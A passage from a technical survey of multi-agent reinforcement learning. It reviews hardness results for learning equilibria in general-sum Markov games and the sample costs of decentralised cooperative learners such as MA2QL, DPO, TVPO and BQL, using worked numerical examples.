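The lower power of H also holds only for long runs, because the theorem of Li, Jiao and colleagues applies only when the number of steps exceeds about SA₁A₂H¹⁰. For the conveyor game with H = 10, this threshold is 8 × 10¹⁰ steps, while V-learning's count for ε = 0.1 is 4 × 10⁸. The threshold dominates the bound unless ε is below about 1/H³, or 0.001 in this example.

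## General-sum Markov games: hardness results and the 2026 upper bounds

V-learning's guarantee covers only the replay of old policies with a shared seed, not the policies that the agents play while learning. It would be better if the agents reached a Nash equilibrium. Even low regret for each agent in the episodes it played would be an improvement, because the history of play would then itself be a CCE. Researchers have proved limits on both goals in general-sum games. The algorithm that Yorulmaz and colleagues published in September 2026 achieves low regret, but the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length.

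### Learners that do not know each other's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if the way a player changes its policy does not depend on the other players' payoffs. The player may know its own payoffs and observe the others' policies. A decentralised learner sees less, so its rule is always uncoupled.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every one-state game, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that update all policies by a smooth differential equation in the current policies, with no randomness, memory or dependence on time. Convergence here means approaching the equilibrium from every starting point and shrinking small disturbances at an exponential rate. The impossibility holds for any set of games that contains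 one particular game and all games with nearly the same payoffs.

One of their proofs uses James Jordan's game, in which three players stand in a circle and each wants to mismatch the next player's action. Each player has two actions. If every mismatch has payoff 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to mix evenly. If player 3 instead receives a payoff of a for one of the two ways of mismatching player 1, then player 1's equilibrium probability of playing one of its actions becomes a/(1 + a), even though its own payoffs have not changed. This is because player 1's mix has to leave player 3 indifferent. The other two players' probabilities stay at one half.

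Suppose players 2 and 3 mix evenly and player 1 plays its first action with probability 0.52. This is the equilibrium of the game with a = 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08, so a convergent rule must leave player 1 there. An uncoupled rule treats player 1 identically in the original game, so it must leave player 1 at 0.52 there too. The same argument applies to every player and every probability near one half, so the rule does not push a player back when only that player has moved away from one half. The diagonal entries of the linearised equation's matrix are therefore all zero. Its eigenvalues then sum to zero, but stability requires them all to have negative real parts.

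This does not contradict the convergence results for zero-sum and potential games. In a zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine its opponent's, and Hart and Mas-Colell point out that knowing a game belongs to a special family can give a player this kind of information. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria. They tentatively suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination has to appear either in the equilibrium concept or in the learning rule.

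Randomness and a little memory remove the impossibility for games with a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2005) gives a rule for players who see everyone's actions and remember two rounds. If all players have just repeated their actions and a player's own action is a best reply, it plays that action again. Otherwise it chooses at random. With probability 1, these random choices eventually lead the players to repeat a pure equilibrium, and from then on nobody changes action. Remembering only one round is not enough in general.

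This is exhaustive search, so it is slow. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a random round hits the equilibrium with probability 1/1,024, and the next round has to repeat it by chance, so the search takes about a million rounds. With thirty players, it takes about 10^18 rounds.

### How much the players have to tell each other

Communication complexity limits how fast any uncoupled rule can find an equilibrium. It is the number of bits that two parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input, here its own payoff table. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that players can simulate an uncoupled rule by announcing their actions in every round, which takes about log₂ N bits per player if each has N actions. If finding an equilibrium takes B bits, the rule therefore needs at least about B/log N rounds. The bound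 also applies to decentralised learners, who see only their own rewards, because each party could work out those rewards from its own table and the announced actions.

Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour used this idea to prove that reaching an exact Nash equilibrium can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of players. According to *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), their hard game for mixed equilibria has a solution whose probabilities take exponentially many digits to write down, so the argument does not carry over to approximate equilibria. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) that, for some fixed accuracy, n players with two actions each need a number of rounds exponential in n to reach an approximate equilibrium.

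*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) raised the two-player bound to N^(2−o(1)) bits. Sending a whole payoff table takes about N² bits, so in the worst case the players can do little better than that. Finding an approximate CCE takes only polylog(N) bits. This is one reason low-regret learning is fast for a CCE and has no comparably fast counterpart for Nash equilibria.

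These bounds are on the number of rounds, and they hold however much the players compute between rounds. The other obstacle to learning is computation. Agents may have all the information they need and still lack a fast way to work out what to do with it, and more data does not solve that problem.

### Why low regret in every state is not enough

In a Markov game, running a separate low-regret bandit algorithm in each state does not guarantee an agent low regret in the whole game.

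Let π_t be agent i's policy in episode t and μ a deviation, which may depend on the whole history of the episode. For a history τ that ends in state s, let d_t(τ) be the probability that τ occurs if agent i plays μ while the others play their episode-t policies. The agent's regret against μ is then exactly

Σ_t Σ_τ d_t(τ) Σ_a [μ(a | τ) − π_t(a | s)] Q_t(s, a).

If the other agents' policies never changed, d_t(τ) would be the same in every episode, and low regret in each state would give low total regret. When those policies change, the weights d_t(τ) vary between episodes, and the agent knows neither the weights nor how they change.

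For example, suppose that in some state action A earns 1 in odd-numbered episodes and 0 in even-numbered ones, and action B does the reverse. An agent that mixes evenly earns 0.5 on average, as would either fixed action, so its regret in that state is zero. But suppose that, because of what the other agents do earlier in the episode, a deviating agent would reach the state only in odd-numbered episodes. By playing A there, it would earn 1 instead of the 0.5 from mixing evenly, and this gain of 0.5 in every second episode does not shrink with time.

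Yorulmaz and colleagues identify these moving weights as the central obstruction to extending the one-state argument. V-learning's replay of old policies avoids the problem.

### Opponents that do not cooperate

In one-state games, low-regret algorithms work against any opponent. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that Markov games are harder for a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions. After K episodes of H steps, any such learner has worst-case regret of at least order min{√(2^H K), K} against the best fixed policy. This regret therefore grows in proportion to K until K reaches about 2^H.

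The hard game works like a combination lock. A secret string of H bits determines the right action at each step, and the learner gets a reward at the end only if every action was right. After each step, the learner sees one of two states, one for "still on the right path" and one for "already wrong", but the opponent randomly swaps their meanings in every episode. The state is therefore random whatever the learner did. Only the final reward is informative, so with H = 20 the learner has to search about a million combinations. A variant of V-learning achieves regret of order K^(2/3) over K episodes against a weaker benchmark, the game's equilibrium value, so about 1/ε³ episodes bring the average shortfall down to ε, ignoring other factors.

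Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved an exponential lower bound on regret that holds even when the learner sees the opponent's actions and the opponent only picks one of H Markov policies at random in each episode. They also gave a game in which regret remains exponential when the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode.

That game has one state, two actions per player and H steps. Only the last step gives a reward, and the learner receives 1 if its action there matches the opponent's. In each episode the opponent draws H random bits and plays them in order. The last bit is independent of everything the learner has seen, so the learner wins half the time whatever it does.

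The comparison policy is fixed in hindsight but may depend on the opponent's earlier actions in the episode. It can therefore use a lookup table that, after each sequence of H − 1 bits, plays the bit that came next when that sequence occurred. With H = 21 there are about a million possible sequences, so in 1,000 episodes the chance that any given sequence occurs again is about one in a thousand. The lookup policy thus wins almost every episode while the learner wins about 500, so the learner's regret is about 500. Regret includes this gap even though the lookup table would not help in episode 1,001.

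In general, if K is below 2^(H−2), more than half of the episodes have a unique sequence on average. The lookup policy wins all of those and can win at least half of the rest by playing the more frequent last bit. It wins at least three quarters overall, which makes the regret at least K/4. (The published proof puts the share of unique sequences itself at three quarters, which is too high when K is near the limit, but the conclusion stands.)

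A Markov policy cannot use the earlier bits, so it has to commit to one last action and wins about half the time. The learner therefore has almost no regret against it. Liu and colleagues show more generally that regret of order √(H⁴S²AK), where A is the number of joint actions, is possible if the opponent reveals its policies and the learner competes only with Markov policies. But their algorithm keeps a weight for every deterministic Markov policy, so its computation grows exponentially.

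They also prove that some cost of this kind is unavoidable, by encoding logical formulas as games. Each formula is a list of clauses, and a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions on true-or-false variables holds. The game has a state for each variable, and the learner's action there sets the variable to true or false. The opponent picks a clause at random at the start of the episode, and the learner wins if its choices satisfy that clause. A fixed policy assigns a value to every variable, so it wins every episode exactly when that assignment satisfies the whole formula.

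If the formula has a solution, a low-regret learner would soon win nearly every episode. If it has none, the learner would lose at least one episode in m on average, where m is the number of clauses. A fast low-regret algorithm could therefore quickly determine whether a formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. This holds even though the learner knows the game and the opponent's possible policies, and sees after each episode which one the opponent used.

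### When every agent runs the same algorithm

Tian and colleagues note that their lower bound does not apply to self-play, where the designer chooses every player's algorithm. This left open whether some efficient algorithm gives every agent low regret when they all run it independently. Foster, Golowich and Kakade showed in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that no such algorithm exists under standard computational assumptions.

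Their proof replaces learning with the easier task of finding a sparse CCE, which is a mixture of a small number of joint policies in each of which the agents act independently. If each agent has low regret over T episodes, the equal mixture of the T joint policies is a sparse CCE. A lower bound for finding a sparse CCE by any means, including a central computer that knows the game, therefore also applies to low-regret learning.

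They then show that finding a sparse CCE can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In outline:

1. Take a one-shot game and let the agents play it many times within one episode. At the start, they draw one of the T joint policies.
2. A deviating agent watches the others' actions and gives more weight to those of the T policies that predicted them well. After a number of repetitions of order log T/ε², its predictions are on average within about ε of what they would be if it knew which policy the others had drawn. For T of one million and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400 repetitions, ignoring constants.
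3. The deviator can therefore play a nearly best reply at most steps. If this gains it almost nothing, the others' policies and its own must already be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at some step of some policy.
4. There are only T policies with H steps each, so a computer can check them all and output the equilibrium.

Whether this rules out a fast algorithm depends on how hard Nash equilibria are to compute, which theorists describe using a class of problems called PPAD. The class is defined by a search task on a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A short program computes the neighbours of any node, and one node is known to start a line. The task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist because the graph is finite, so the known line has to end. But if node names are 100 bits long, there are about 10^30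 nodes, and following the line could take nearly that many steps.

PPAD is the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore solve every problem in the class in polynomial time, but most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD.

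Foster, Golowich and Kakade prove that if PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no polynomial-time algorithm can give both agents low regret in every two-agent Markov game when the agents play Markov policies. They extend the result to history-dependent policies in games with three agents, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems in polynomial time either.

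Their third result needs no assumption about computation. When the game is unknown, an algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of agents. With two or three agents, a central learner could estimate all the transitions and rewards from polynomially many episodes, so computation is the only obstacle.

The computational hardness results do not apply to V-learning and SPoCMAR because their agents make common random draws during the episode, so their output is not a small mixture of independent policies. But if the assumption about PPAD holds, the policies V-learning plays while learning cannot have low regret in every game.

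Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed that computing stationary Markov CCEs is PPAD-hard. This hardness is also computational, so more samples cannot remove it.

| Source | What the result rules out | Obstacle | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göös and Rubinstein | Approximate Nash equilibrium in far fewer than N² rounds | Samples | None |
| Tian and colleagues | Low regret against any opponent whose actions are hidden, in fewer than about 2^H episodes | Samples | None |
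| Liu and colleagues, random bits | Low regret against history-dependent policies, even if the opponent reveals its policies | Samples | None |
| Liu and colleagues, logical formulas | Low regret in polynomial time, even in a known game | Computation | No fast randomised algorithm for NP |
| Foster, Golowich and Kakade, known game | Low regret for every agent in polynomial time | Computation | No fast algorithm for PPAD |
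| Foster, Golowich and Kakade, unknown game | Low regret for every agent without exponentially many episodes in the number of agents | Samples | None |
| Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang | Stationary Markov CCE in polynomial time | Computation | No fast algorithm for PPAD |

### Slow learning at the start of the episode, fast learning at the end

The algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues retains the exponential dependence but controls the moving weights directly. In every state and at every step of the episode, each agent updates its policy by optimistic mirror descent, using the last episode's Q-values to predict the next episode's. Regret then depends on how much the Q-values change between episodes, not on how large they are.

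The weights d_t(τ) at step h depend only on the policies at earlier steps. The agents therefore learn slowest at the first step of the episode and fastest at the last, which is timescale separation within an episode. The step size at step h is proportional to T^(−α_h), where α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1). After T episodes, the history of play is a CCE with an error of at most

C · T^(−3/(3H+1)),

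where C grows polynomially with H and the number of agents.

The exponent arises because, ignoring constants, reaching an error of ε requires each step to learn 1/ε times more slowly than the next one. With H = 5 and ε = 0.1, the step sizes from the last step to the first are 0.46, 0.046, 0.0046, 0.00046 and 0.000046. A policy with a step size of 0.000046 needs about 21,500 episodes to move substantially, and its average regret falls to 0.1 only after ten times as many, or about 2 × 10⁵. Every additional step in the episode multiplies the count by 1/ε, so at H = 10 it is about 2 × 10^10. V-learning's count for the conveyor game at H = 10 was 4 × 10⁷.

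The theorem requires (C/ε)^(H+1/3) episodes, so the constant C greatly increases the requirement because it is also raised to the power H + 1/3. For two agents with two actions each and the most favourable base step size, C is about 4,200 at H = 5 and 31,000 at H = 10. At ε = 0.1, the theorem then requires about 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^56 episodes, respectively.

This theorem also assumes that after every episode each agent receives its exact Q-values for all states and all its own actions. A decentralised learner has no such source. A second theorem covers agents that see only their own trajectories, with two changes:

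- The agents hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes and estimate the Q-values from each block. They exchange nothing, but they have to use the same blocks, which is implicit coordination.
- Every agent plays each action with a minimum probability, and the game must then reach every state at every step with probability at least κ. This coverage assumption excludes games in which some states are hard to reach.

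The exponent of the main factor stays the same, but the blocks are long. For the conveyor game (κ = 0.1), with H = 5, ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent failure probability, the formula gives about 5 × 10^13 episodes per block.

The researchers tested both versions on four small games, including a congestion game and a three-player public-goods game. The version that learns from trajectories used 1,000 blocks of 500 episodes. The largest gain from deviating fell in all four games under both versions. These results suggest that the method can work in practice, but they do not test the bound because the theorem requires far longer blocks.

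### Discounted games and the matching hardness result

In a discounted game that never ends, rewards far in the future hardly matter, so the agents can learn on a shortened game and play uniformly at random afterwards. For an error of ε, Yorulmaz and colleagues cut the game off after about log(2/((1 − γ)ε))/log(1/γ) steps, so the missing rewards add at most ε/2 to the error. For a fixed γ, this length grows as log(1/ε), and the number of episodes is about (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), up to constants in the exponent and other factors. This is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, and the researchers describe it as apparently the first sub-exponential guarantee for learners of this kind in discounted general-sum games.

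The number of episodes rises steeply with the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the shortened game has six steps and the formula gives about 2 × 10⁸ episodes, ignoring C. With γ = 0.9, it has 51 steps and the count is about 10⁶⁷. Reducing ε to 0.01 at γ = 0.9 gives 73 steps and about 10¹⁶⁹ episodes. V-learning on the same 51-step version of the conveyor game would need about 5 × 10¹¹ episodes, again ignoring constants, so the shared seed greatly reduces the number required.

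The paper also proves a lower bound by adapting the construction of Foster, Golowich and Kakade. The proof uses a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, which states that the line-following problem takes time exponential in the length of its description. Under that hypothesis, computing even a rough Nash equilibrium of a game with n actions per player takes about n^(log n) time. It follows that, for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sparse CCE whose error shrinks as a certain power of the game's size.

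Yorulmaz and colleagues argue that a quasi-polynomial algorithm is about the best one can hope for, but they acknowledge a gap between the upper and lower bounds. The lower bound rules out polynomial time but does not show that the exponents in the upper bound are necessary. It also requires the error to shrink as the game grows, because discounting makes each later repetition of the one-shot game worth less. It therefore does not apply to a fixed accuracy such as 0.1. Because it limits computation, it does not show that a small number of agents need more than polynomially many samples.

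### Competing only with Markov policies

An alternative is to accept a weaker guarantee. Liad Erez and colleagues had already obtained low regret against deviations to a fixed Markov policy when all agents run the same algorithm. But an agent facing a mixture of policies can often gain by using the history to infer which one the others are playing, as in step 2 of the hardness proof. A guarantee against Markov deviations does not cover that gain, and Foster, Golowich and Kakade think such a guarantee may be too weak in general. The guarantee of Yorulmaz and colleagues covers all history-dependent deviations.

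The two papers describe the result of Erez and colleagues differently. Foster, Golowich and Kakade mention only the restriction to Markov deviations and regard the problem as solved in that setting. Yorulmaz and colleagues add a second restriction, that agents may affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions, and they list as open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for Markov policies in general games. If the second restriction applies, the result does not cover even the conveyor game, where both robots' actions determine whether the belt runs.

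## Deep cooperative learners and the cost of fresh data

The hardness results above concern games where agents' rewards can differ arbitrarily. Engineers who want agents to cooperate usually give them one shared reward, and often replace tables with neural networks, which can handle inputs such as camera images or a robot's joint angles. Most convergence proofs for decentralised learners of this kind are asymptotic. The number of samples these learners need depends largely on whether an agent can reuse stored experience or has to collect new data whenever any agent changes its policy.

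### Why stored experience goes out of date

Off-policy learners usually store past transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it. In the opening example of non-stationarity, robot 1 picked the wrong action because half its stored data came from when its partner played A with probability 0.8, and that probability had since dropped to 0.2.

*MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) bounds the resulting error in an agent's learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Let D be the total variation distance between the partners' current policies and their average policy in the buffer, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The error is at most (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) · r_max · D, where r_max is the largest reward. In the example D is 0.3, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 3.3. The actual errors are much smaller, with the target for A about 0.22 too high and the target for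 B about 0.14 too low. Together they still exceed B's true advantage of 0.22, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues describe some partial remedies. The fingerprint method adds the training iteration and exploration rate to each stored state, so the network can tell old data from new. Another method gives more weight to recent experience. On-policy methods instead discard their data after each update.

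### Learning in turns

In MA2QL (multi-agent alternate Q-learning), one agent runs Q-learning while the others hold their policies fixed, then the next agent takes its turn. Taking turns is a form of implicit coordination, like the exploration phases of decentralised Q-learning, except that only one agent revises its policy at a time.

Because the agents share a reward, the joint value does not fall in any state when one agent switches to its best reply and the others stay as they are. The values are bounded above, so they converge. No agent can then gain by changing its policy alone, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The theorem assumes that each agent has a single best action in every state and finishes each turn with a Q-table within ε of the correct one.

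Su and colleagues also bound the number of sweeps in a turn, where a sweep updates the whole table using the exact transition probabilities. For the conveyor game with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.17, their formula gives 68 sweeps. A real learner has to estimate those probabilities from samples collected during the current turn. With N agents, K rounds and M samples per turn, learning takes N·K·M environment steps. The theorem gives neither K nor M, but both can be estimated.

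M follows from the bound for a single Q-learner in a fixed environment, whose main term is 1/(μ_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²). The minimum Q-value separation in the conveyor game is about 0.35, so an error of ε = 0.17 never reverses the order of a robot's two actions. If only the learning robot explores, and it plays A and B equally often, the least favourable partner is one that always plays B. The rarest state-action pair then makes up a share μ_min = 0.175 of the steps, and M is about two million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

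To bound K, let Δ be the minimum Q-value separation. If an agent's policy is not a best reply, in some state its action is worse than the best one by at least Δ. Switching to the best reply raises the value of that state by at least Δ and lowers no other. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of all S states add up to at most S/(1 − γ), so at most S/((1 − γ)Δ) turns can improve the policy. Every round before equilibrium contains at least one such turn. For the conveyor game, the bound is 57 rounds, or about 2 × 57 × 2 million ≈ 230 million steps. One turn is enough in this game, because the robots reach an equilibrium as soon as one copies the other, so a single round of four million steps would suffice.

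This count grows polynomially with the number of states, the horizon and 1/Δ, whereas the number of phases in the bound for decentralised Q-learning grows exponentially with the number of states. But M becomes enormous when μ_min is very small. This can happen if only one agent explores at a time, because it may hardly ever reach a state that requires a partner's cooperation.

### What MA2QL does in practice

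The neural-network version of MA2QL does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its agents save samples by keeping transitions from earlier turns in the replay buffer. Su and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may then not be guaranteed. In their simulated-robot tasks, the buffer held a million transitions and a turn lasted 8,000 updates. With at least one update per environment step, a full buffer covers at least 125 turns.

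MA2QL and independent Q-learning had the same number of environment steps and the same number of updates per agent, and each ran with five random seeds. In a random game with 30 states, three agents and five actions each, where the agents used tables, MA2QL came close to the optimum in under 100 learning steps. Independent Q-learning took about 2,000 steps to settle on a lower return. With neural networks, MA2QL ended ahead in all the robot tasks. In two of the three particle-world tasks, where agents move around a plane, independent Q-learning was ahead early in training, but MA2QL overtook it.

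A one-state game with three actions shows the effect of a fixed partner more clearly. MA2QL found the best joint action, worth 11, while independent Q-learning settled on one it estimated at 6.9. Even when the learner explored completely at random, MA2QL estimated the three actions at 11, −30 and 0. Independent Q-learners that explored at random estimated the best action at −6.3, the average of those three payoffs, because their partners were exploring too.

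### Policy updates that should never lower the return

Policy-based methods limit how far each update can move a policy. Most build on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015 for single agents. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return and let the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measure how much better action a is than the policy's average. For a central learner that controls the joint policy, TRPO gives

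J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL_max.

L is the gain predicted from the old policy's data. It sums the old policy's advantages, weighted by the new action probabilities and by how often the old policy visits each state. KL_max is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in any state, where the divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The right-hand side is a surrogate objective, which the learner maximises in place of J. The surrogate is zero if the policy stays the same, so its maximum is at least zero and the return cannot fall.

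Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler approximation. It drops the penalty, and its objective stops improving once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range around 1. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs PPO with its own advantage, A_i(s, a_i), which averages over its partners' actions under their old policies. In 2020 IPPO matched or beat several centrally trained methods on StarCraft combat tasks, which revived interest in decentralised learning.

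IPPO has no such guarantee, because each agent predicts the effect of changing its policy as if its partners' policies were fixed. Suppose robot 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and robot 2 with probability 0.2, so the belt runs 31 per cent of the time. From its own data, robot 1 would predict that always playing B raises this to 50 per cent, and robot 2 would predict that always playing A raises it to 74 per cent. If both make the change, they always mismatch and the belt runs 10 per cent of the time. If robot 1 shifts its probability by only 0.1 towards B and robot 2 by 0.1 towards A, the belt runs 37 per cent of the time. Small steps therefore help, but *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization* (2023) warns that they make decentralised learning much slower.

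### A guarantee that the agents can meet by standing still

Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, derived a surrogate that splits into one part per agent. The algorithm, DPO, has each of the N agents maximise

L_i/N − M̃ · √KL_i − C · KL_i,

where L_i is the gain predicted by the agent's own data and KL_i is the largest change in its policy in any state. The constants are M̃ = 2A_max/(1 − γ) and C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)², with A_max the largest absolute advantage of any joint action. The term in M̃ covers the error from ignoring the partners' changes. The sum of the N objectives is a lower bound on the improvement in J, and each agent can secure at least zero by not moving. The return therefore never falls, and because it has an upper limit, it converges.

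With these constants, however, the exact algorithm meets its guarantee by never changing any agent's policy. Advantages average to zero under the old policy, so L_i depends only on the change in the agent's policy, and it is at most M̃ · √KL_i. The objective divides L_i by N and then subtracts all of M̃ · √KL_i, so any policy change makes the objective negative. If robot 2 in the example raises its probability of A from 0.2 to 0.3, its share of the predicted gain is 0.24, while the two penalties are 1.7 and 4.9.

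Su and Lu note that the constants are large and would make the steps small. Their practical version replaces them with two coefficients that double when the policy changes too much and halve when it changes too little. It also uses the average divergence instead of the largest. They concede that this version may lose the guarantee. It outperformed IPPO in most of their tasks, with five seeds per task, so the form of the penalty seems useful. In a random game with 100 states and six agents, the final return was still well below the optimum. The result also depended on the target size of a policy change. Targets of 0.001 and 0.01 gave low returns, and a target of 1 made the return fluctuate.

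TVPO, a later algorithm by the same two researchers, measures policy change by total variation distance. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, each agent maximises, in every state,

Σ π_i(a_i | s) Q_i(s, a_i) − ω · TV(π_i, π_i_old), with the sum over a_i.

For a suitable ω, the agents can do this independently and the return rises monotonically. Both terms are linear in the probability that the agent moves, so in the exact solution an agent takes all the probability from any action whose Q-value is more than ω below the best, and none from the others. If ω is larger than the spread of its Q-values, its policy does not change. The practical version again replaces the large constant with an adaptive coefficient.

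Even if the agents move, a monotone-improvement proof gives no rate. A run could gain 0.001 on its first update and half as much on each update as on the one before. It would then converge after a total gain of 0.002, even if the optimum were 5 higher. The proof for potential games by Leonardos and colleagues gives a rate because it also establishes a minimum gain per update. A rate for DPO or TVPO would need a similar minimum, with constants that allow the agents to move.

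### How much data it takes to see a small gain

The monotone-improvement proofs also assume exact advantages, but real agents estimate them from fresh samples. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published bound.

Suppose an agent has two actions in a state, plays A with probability p and considers moving a small probability x from B to A. If A is better by d, the predicted gain is x·d. Each visit gives one noisy return with standard deviation σ, which the agent weights by x/p after A and by −x/(1 − p) after B. The average over n visits then has a standard error of about σx/√(p(1 − p)n). For the gain to be at least twice the standard error, the agent needs

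n ≥ 4σ² / (p(1 − p)d²).

The step size x cancels, so smaller steps do not reduce the number of visits needed. That number depends on d, the difference between the actions. In the conveyor game σ is about 1. If robot 1 plays both actions equally often and robot 2 plays A with probability 0.8, then d is 0.49 and about 70 visits suffice. If robot 2 plays A with probability 0.4, close to the point where robot 1's actions are equally good, d is 0.018 and about 49,000 visits are needed.

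If the return converges, the gains per update must shrink towards zero because their sum is finite. The noise does not shrink, since the environment stays equally random throughout training. Suppose d is 1/t at the t-th update, with p = 0.5 and σ = 1. The t-th update then needs 16t² visits, and 100 updates need about 5.4 million, with more than a quarter of those visits used for the last ten updates. If agents learned in turns, each would need that much data.

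Real learners do not check every update in this way, and their errors partly cancel over many updates. The calculation still shows why a fixed batch size that works well early in training can leave later updates mostly noise, and why reusing old data is attractive.

### Treating old data as a sample of what partners might do

Jiang and Lu (2023), in *Best Possible Q-Learning*, turn the changing data to their advantage. Each past policy of the partners gives one possible transition model, meaning one set of probabilities P_i(s′ | s, a_i). In their algorithm, BQL, an agent values each action under the most favourable of these models:

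Q_i(s, a_i) = max over P_i of E[r + γ max Q_i(s′, a_i′)].

Here E is the average over next states s′ drawn from P_i. In the conveyor game, the best-case probability that the belt runs is 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B, so both robots choose A and reach the best joint policy. Independent policy gradient and MA2QL are only guaranteed to reach some Nash equilibrium.

An older optimistic method, distributed Q-learning, keeps the highest target computed so far for each action. This works only when transitions are deterministic. In the conveyor game, the belt sometimes runs after either action, so A and B would get the same value. BQL avoids this by averaging over next states within each model before taking the maximum.

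If every model is available at every update, each update of the whole table multiplies the error by γ, so 43 updates reduce it from 9.1 to 0.1 in the conveyor game. Checking every model takes a lot of computation, so a simplified version draws one at random and raises Q_i only if that model gives a higher value. The proof for this version relies on the fact that a rising sequence with an upper bound converges, so again it gives no rate. Both versions reach the optimal joint policy if it is unique, and Jiang and Lu use a separate method for ties.

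A convergence rate would require a lower bound p on the probability of drawing the best model for a given state and action. Because Q_i never falls, the error shrinks by a factor of γ once every state-action pair has drawn its best model at least once. With p = 1/2, as in the conveyor game, 12 draws per pair are enough for each reduction, and about 520 table updates bring the error to 0.1 with probability 95 per cent. With ten agents that have two actions each, p is 1/512 if every combination of partner actions is equally likely, and each reduction takes thousands of draws.

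A sample bound would also have to control estimation error, because taking the maximum selects estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose the true chance that the belt runs is 0.6 and a robot estimates it separately from 100 buffers with 25 visits each. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.85. Jiang and Lu soften the maximum in their neural-network version for this reason, so the proof does not cover that version.

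The table version of BQL collects its models in epochs. In each epoch, every agent plays a fixed deterministic policy, except for random choices in some states, and stores the data in a separate buffer. Jiang and Lu estimate that BQL ideally needs as many small buffers as there are joint actions, which they consider very efficient. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the amount of experience needed can too. The network version keeps a single buffer and relies on changes in the partners' policies to supply different models.

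### Learning at different speeds

When agents learn in turns, each batch of data trains only one of them, although all of them could learn from it. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise in which one agent learns at a fast rate and the others at a slow one. After a fixed number of training steps, another agent takes the fast rate. Setting the slow rate equal to the fast one gives independent learning, and setting it to zero makes the agents learn in turns. The players in the zero-sum method of Daskalakis and colleagues also learn at different speeds, but they never exchange roles.

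They motivate the method with an example in which three agents each take a noisy measurement of the same number, and agent i reports K_i times its measurement. The team wants the average report to be as close as possible to the number. The noise variance is half the variance of the number, so agent i's best reply is K_i = 2 − (2/3) × (the sum of the other two agents' multipliers), and the optimum is K_i = 6/7 for all three.

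If the agents start at zero and all switch to their best replies at once, the multiples go to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, and diverge. Their distance from the optimum grows by a third at each step. If the agents take turns instead, the first moves to 2, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.22, and in the long run each round of three turns multiplies the error by about 0.54.

Simultaneous learning also converges in this example if the agents take smaller steps. If each agent moves three quarters of the way to its best reply, every update multiplies the error by at most 0.75. Three such updates use as many batches of data as one round of turns and reduce the error to at most 0.42 of its starting size. Learning in turns is therefore safer here but uses more data.

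The example has an explicit rate because the objective is quadratic. For general cooperative games, Nekoei and colleagues prove that learning in turns converges when every agent computes exact best replies. The proof again relies on the return rising and having an upper limit, and it does not cover their neural-network algorithms. They tested versions of independent PPO and independent Q-learning with fast and slow learning rates on 12 cooperative tasks. On most tasks, these versions outperformed both simultaneous learning at equal rates and learning in turns.

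### Recent measurements

Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the off-policy method HASAC with the on-policy methods HAPPO and MAPPO. All three train with central information, so the comparison is about data reuse, not decentralisation. The table gives each method's highest average return during training, over three seeds. It also includes their own decentralised method, DDPL, which stores its experience in a buffer.

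| Task | HASAC (off-policy) | Better of HAPPO and MAPPO (on-policy) | DDPL | Environment steps for DDPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, 2 agents | 6,302 | 5,882 | 6,650 | 10 million |
| Ant robot, 4 agents | 6,409 | 6,176 | 6,460 | 10 million |
| Ant robot, 8 agents | 6,205 | 5,950 | 6,633 | 10 million |
| Humanoid standing up, 17 agents | 160,699 | 167,492 | 172,374 | 10 million |
| Particle world, reference task | −9.6 | −14.2 | −10.4 | 5 million |
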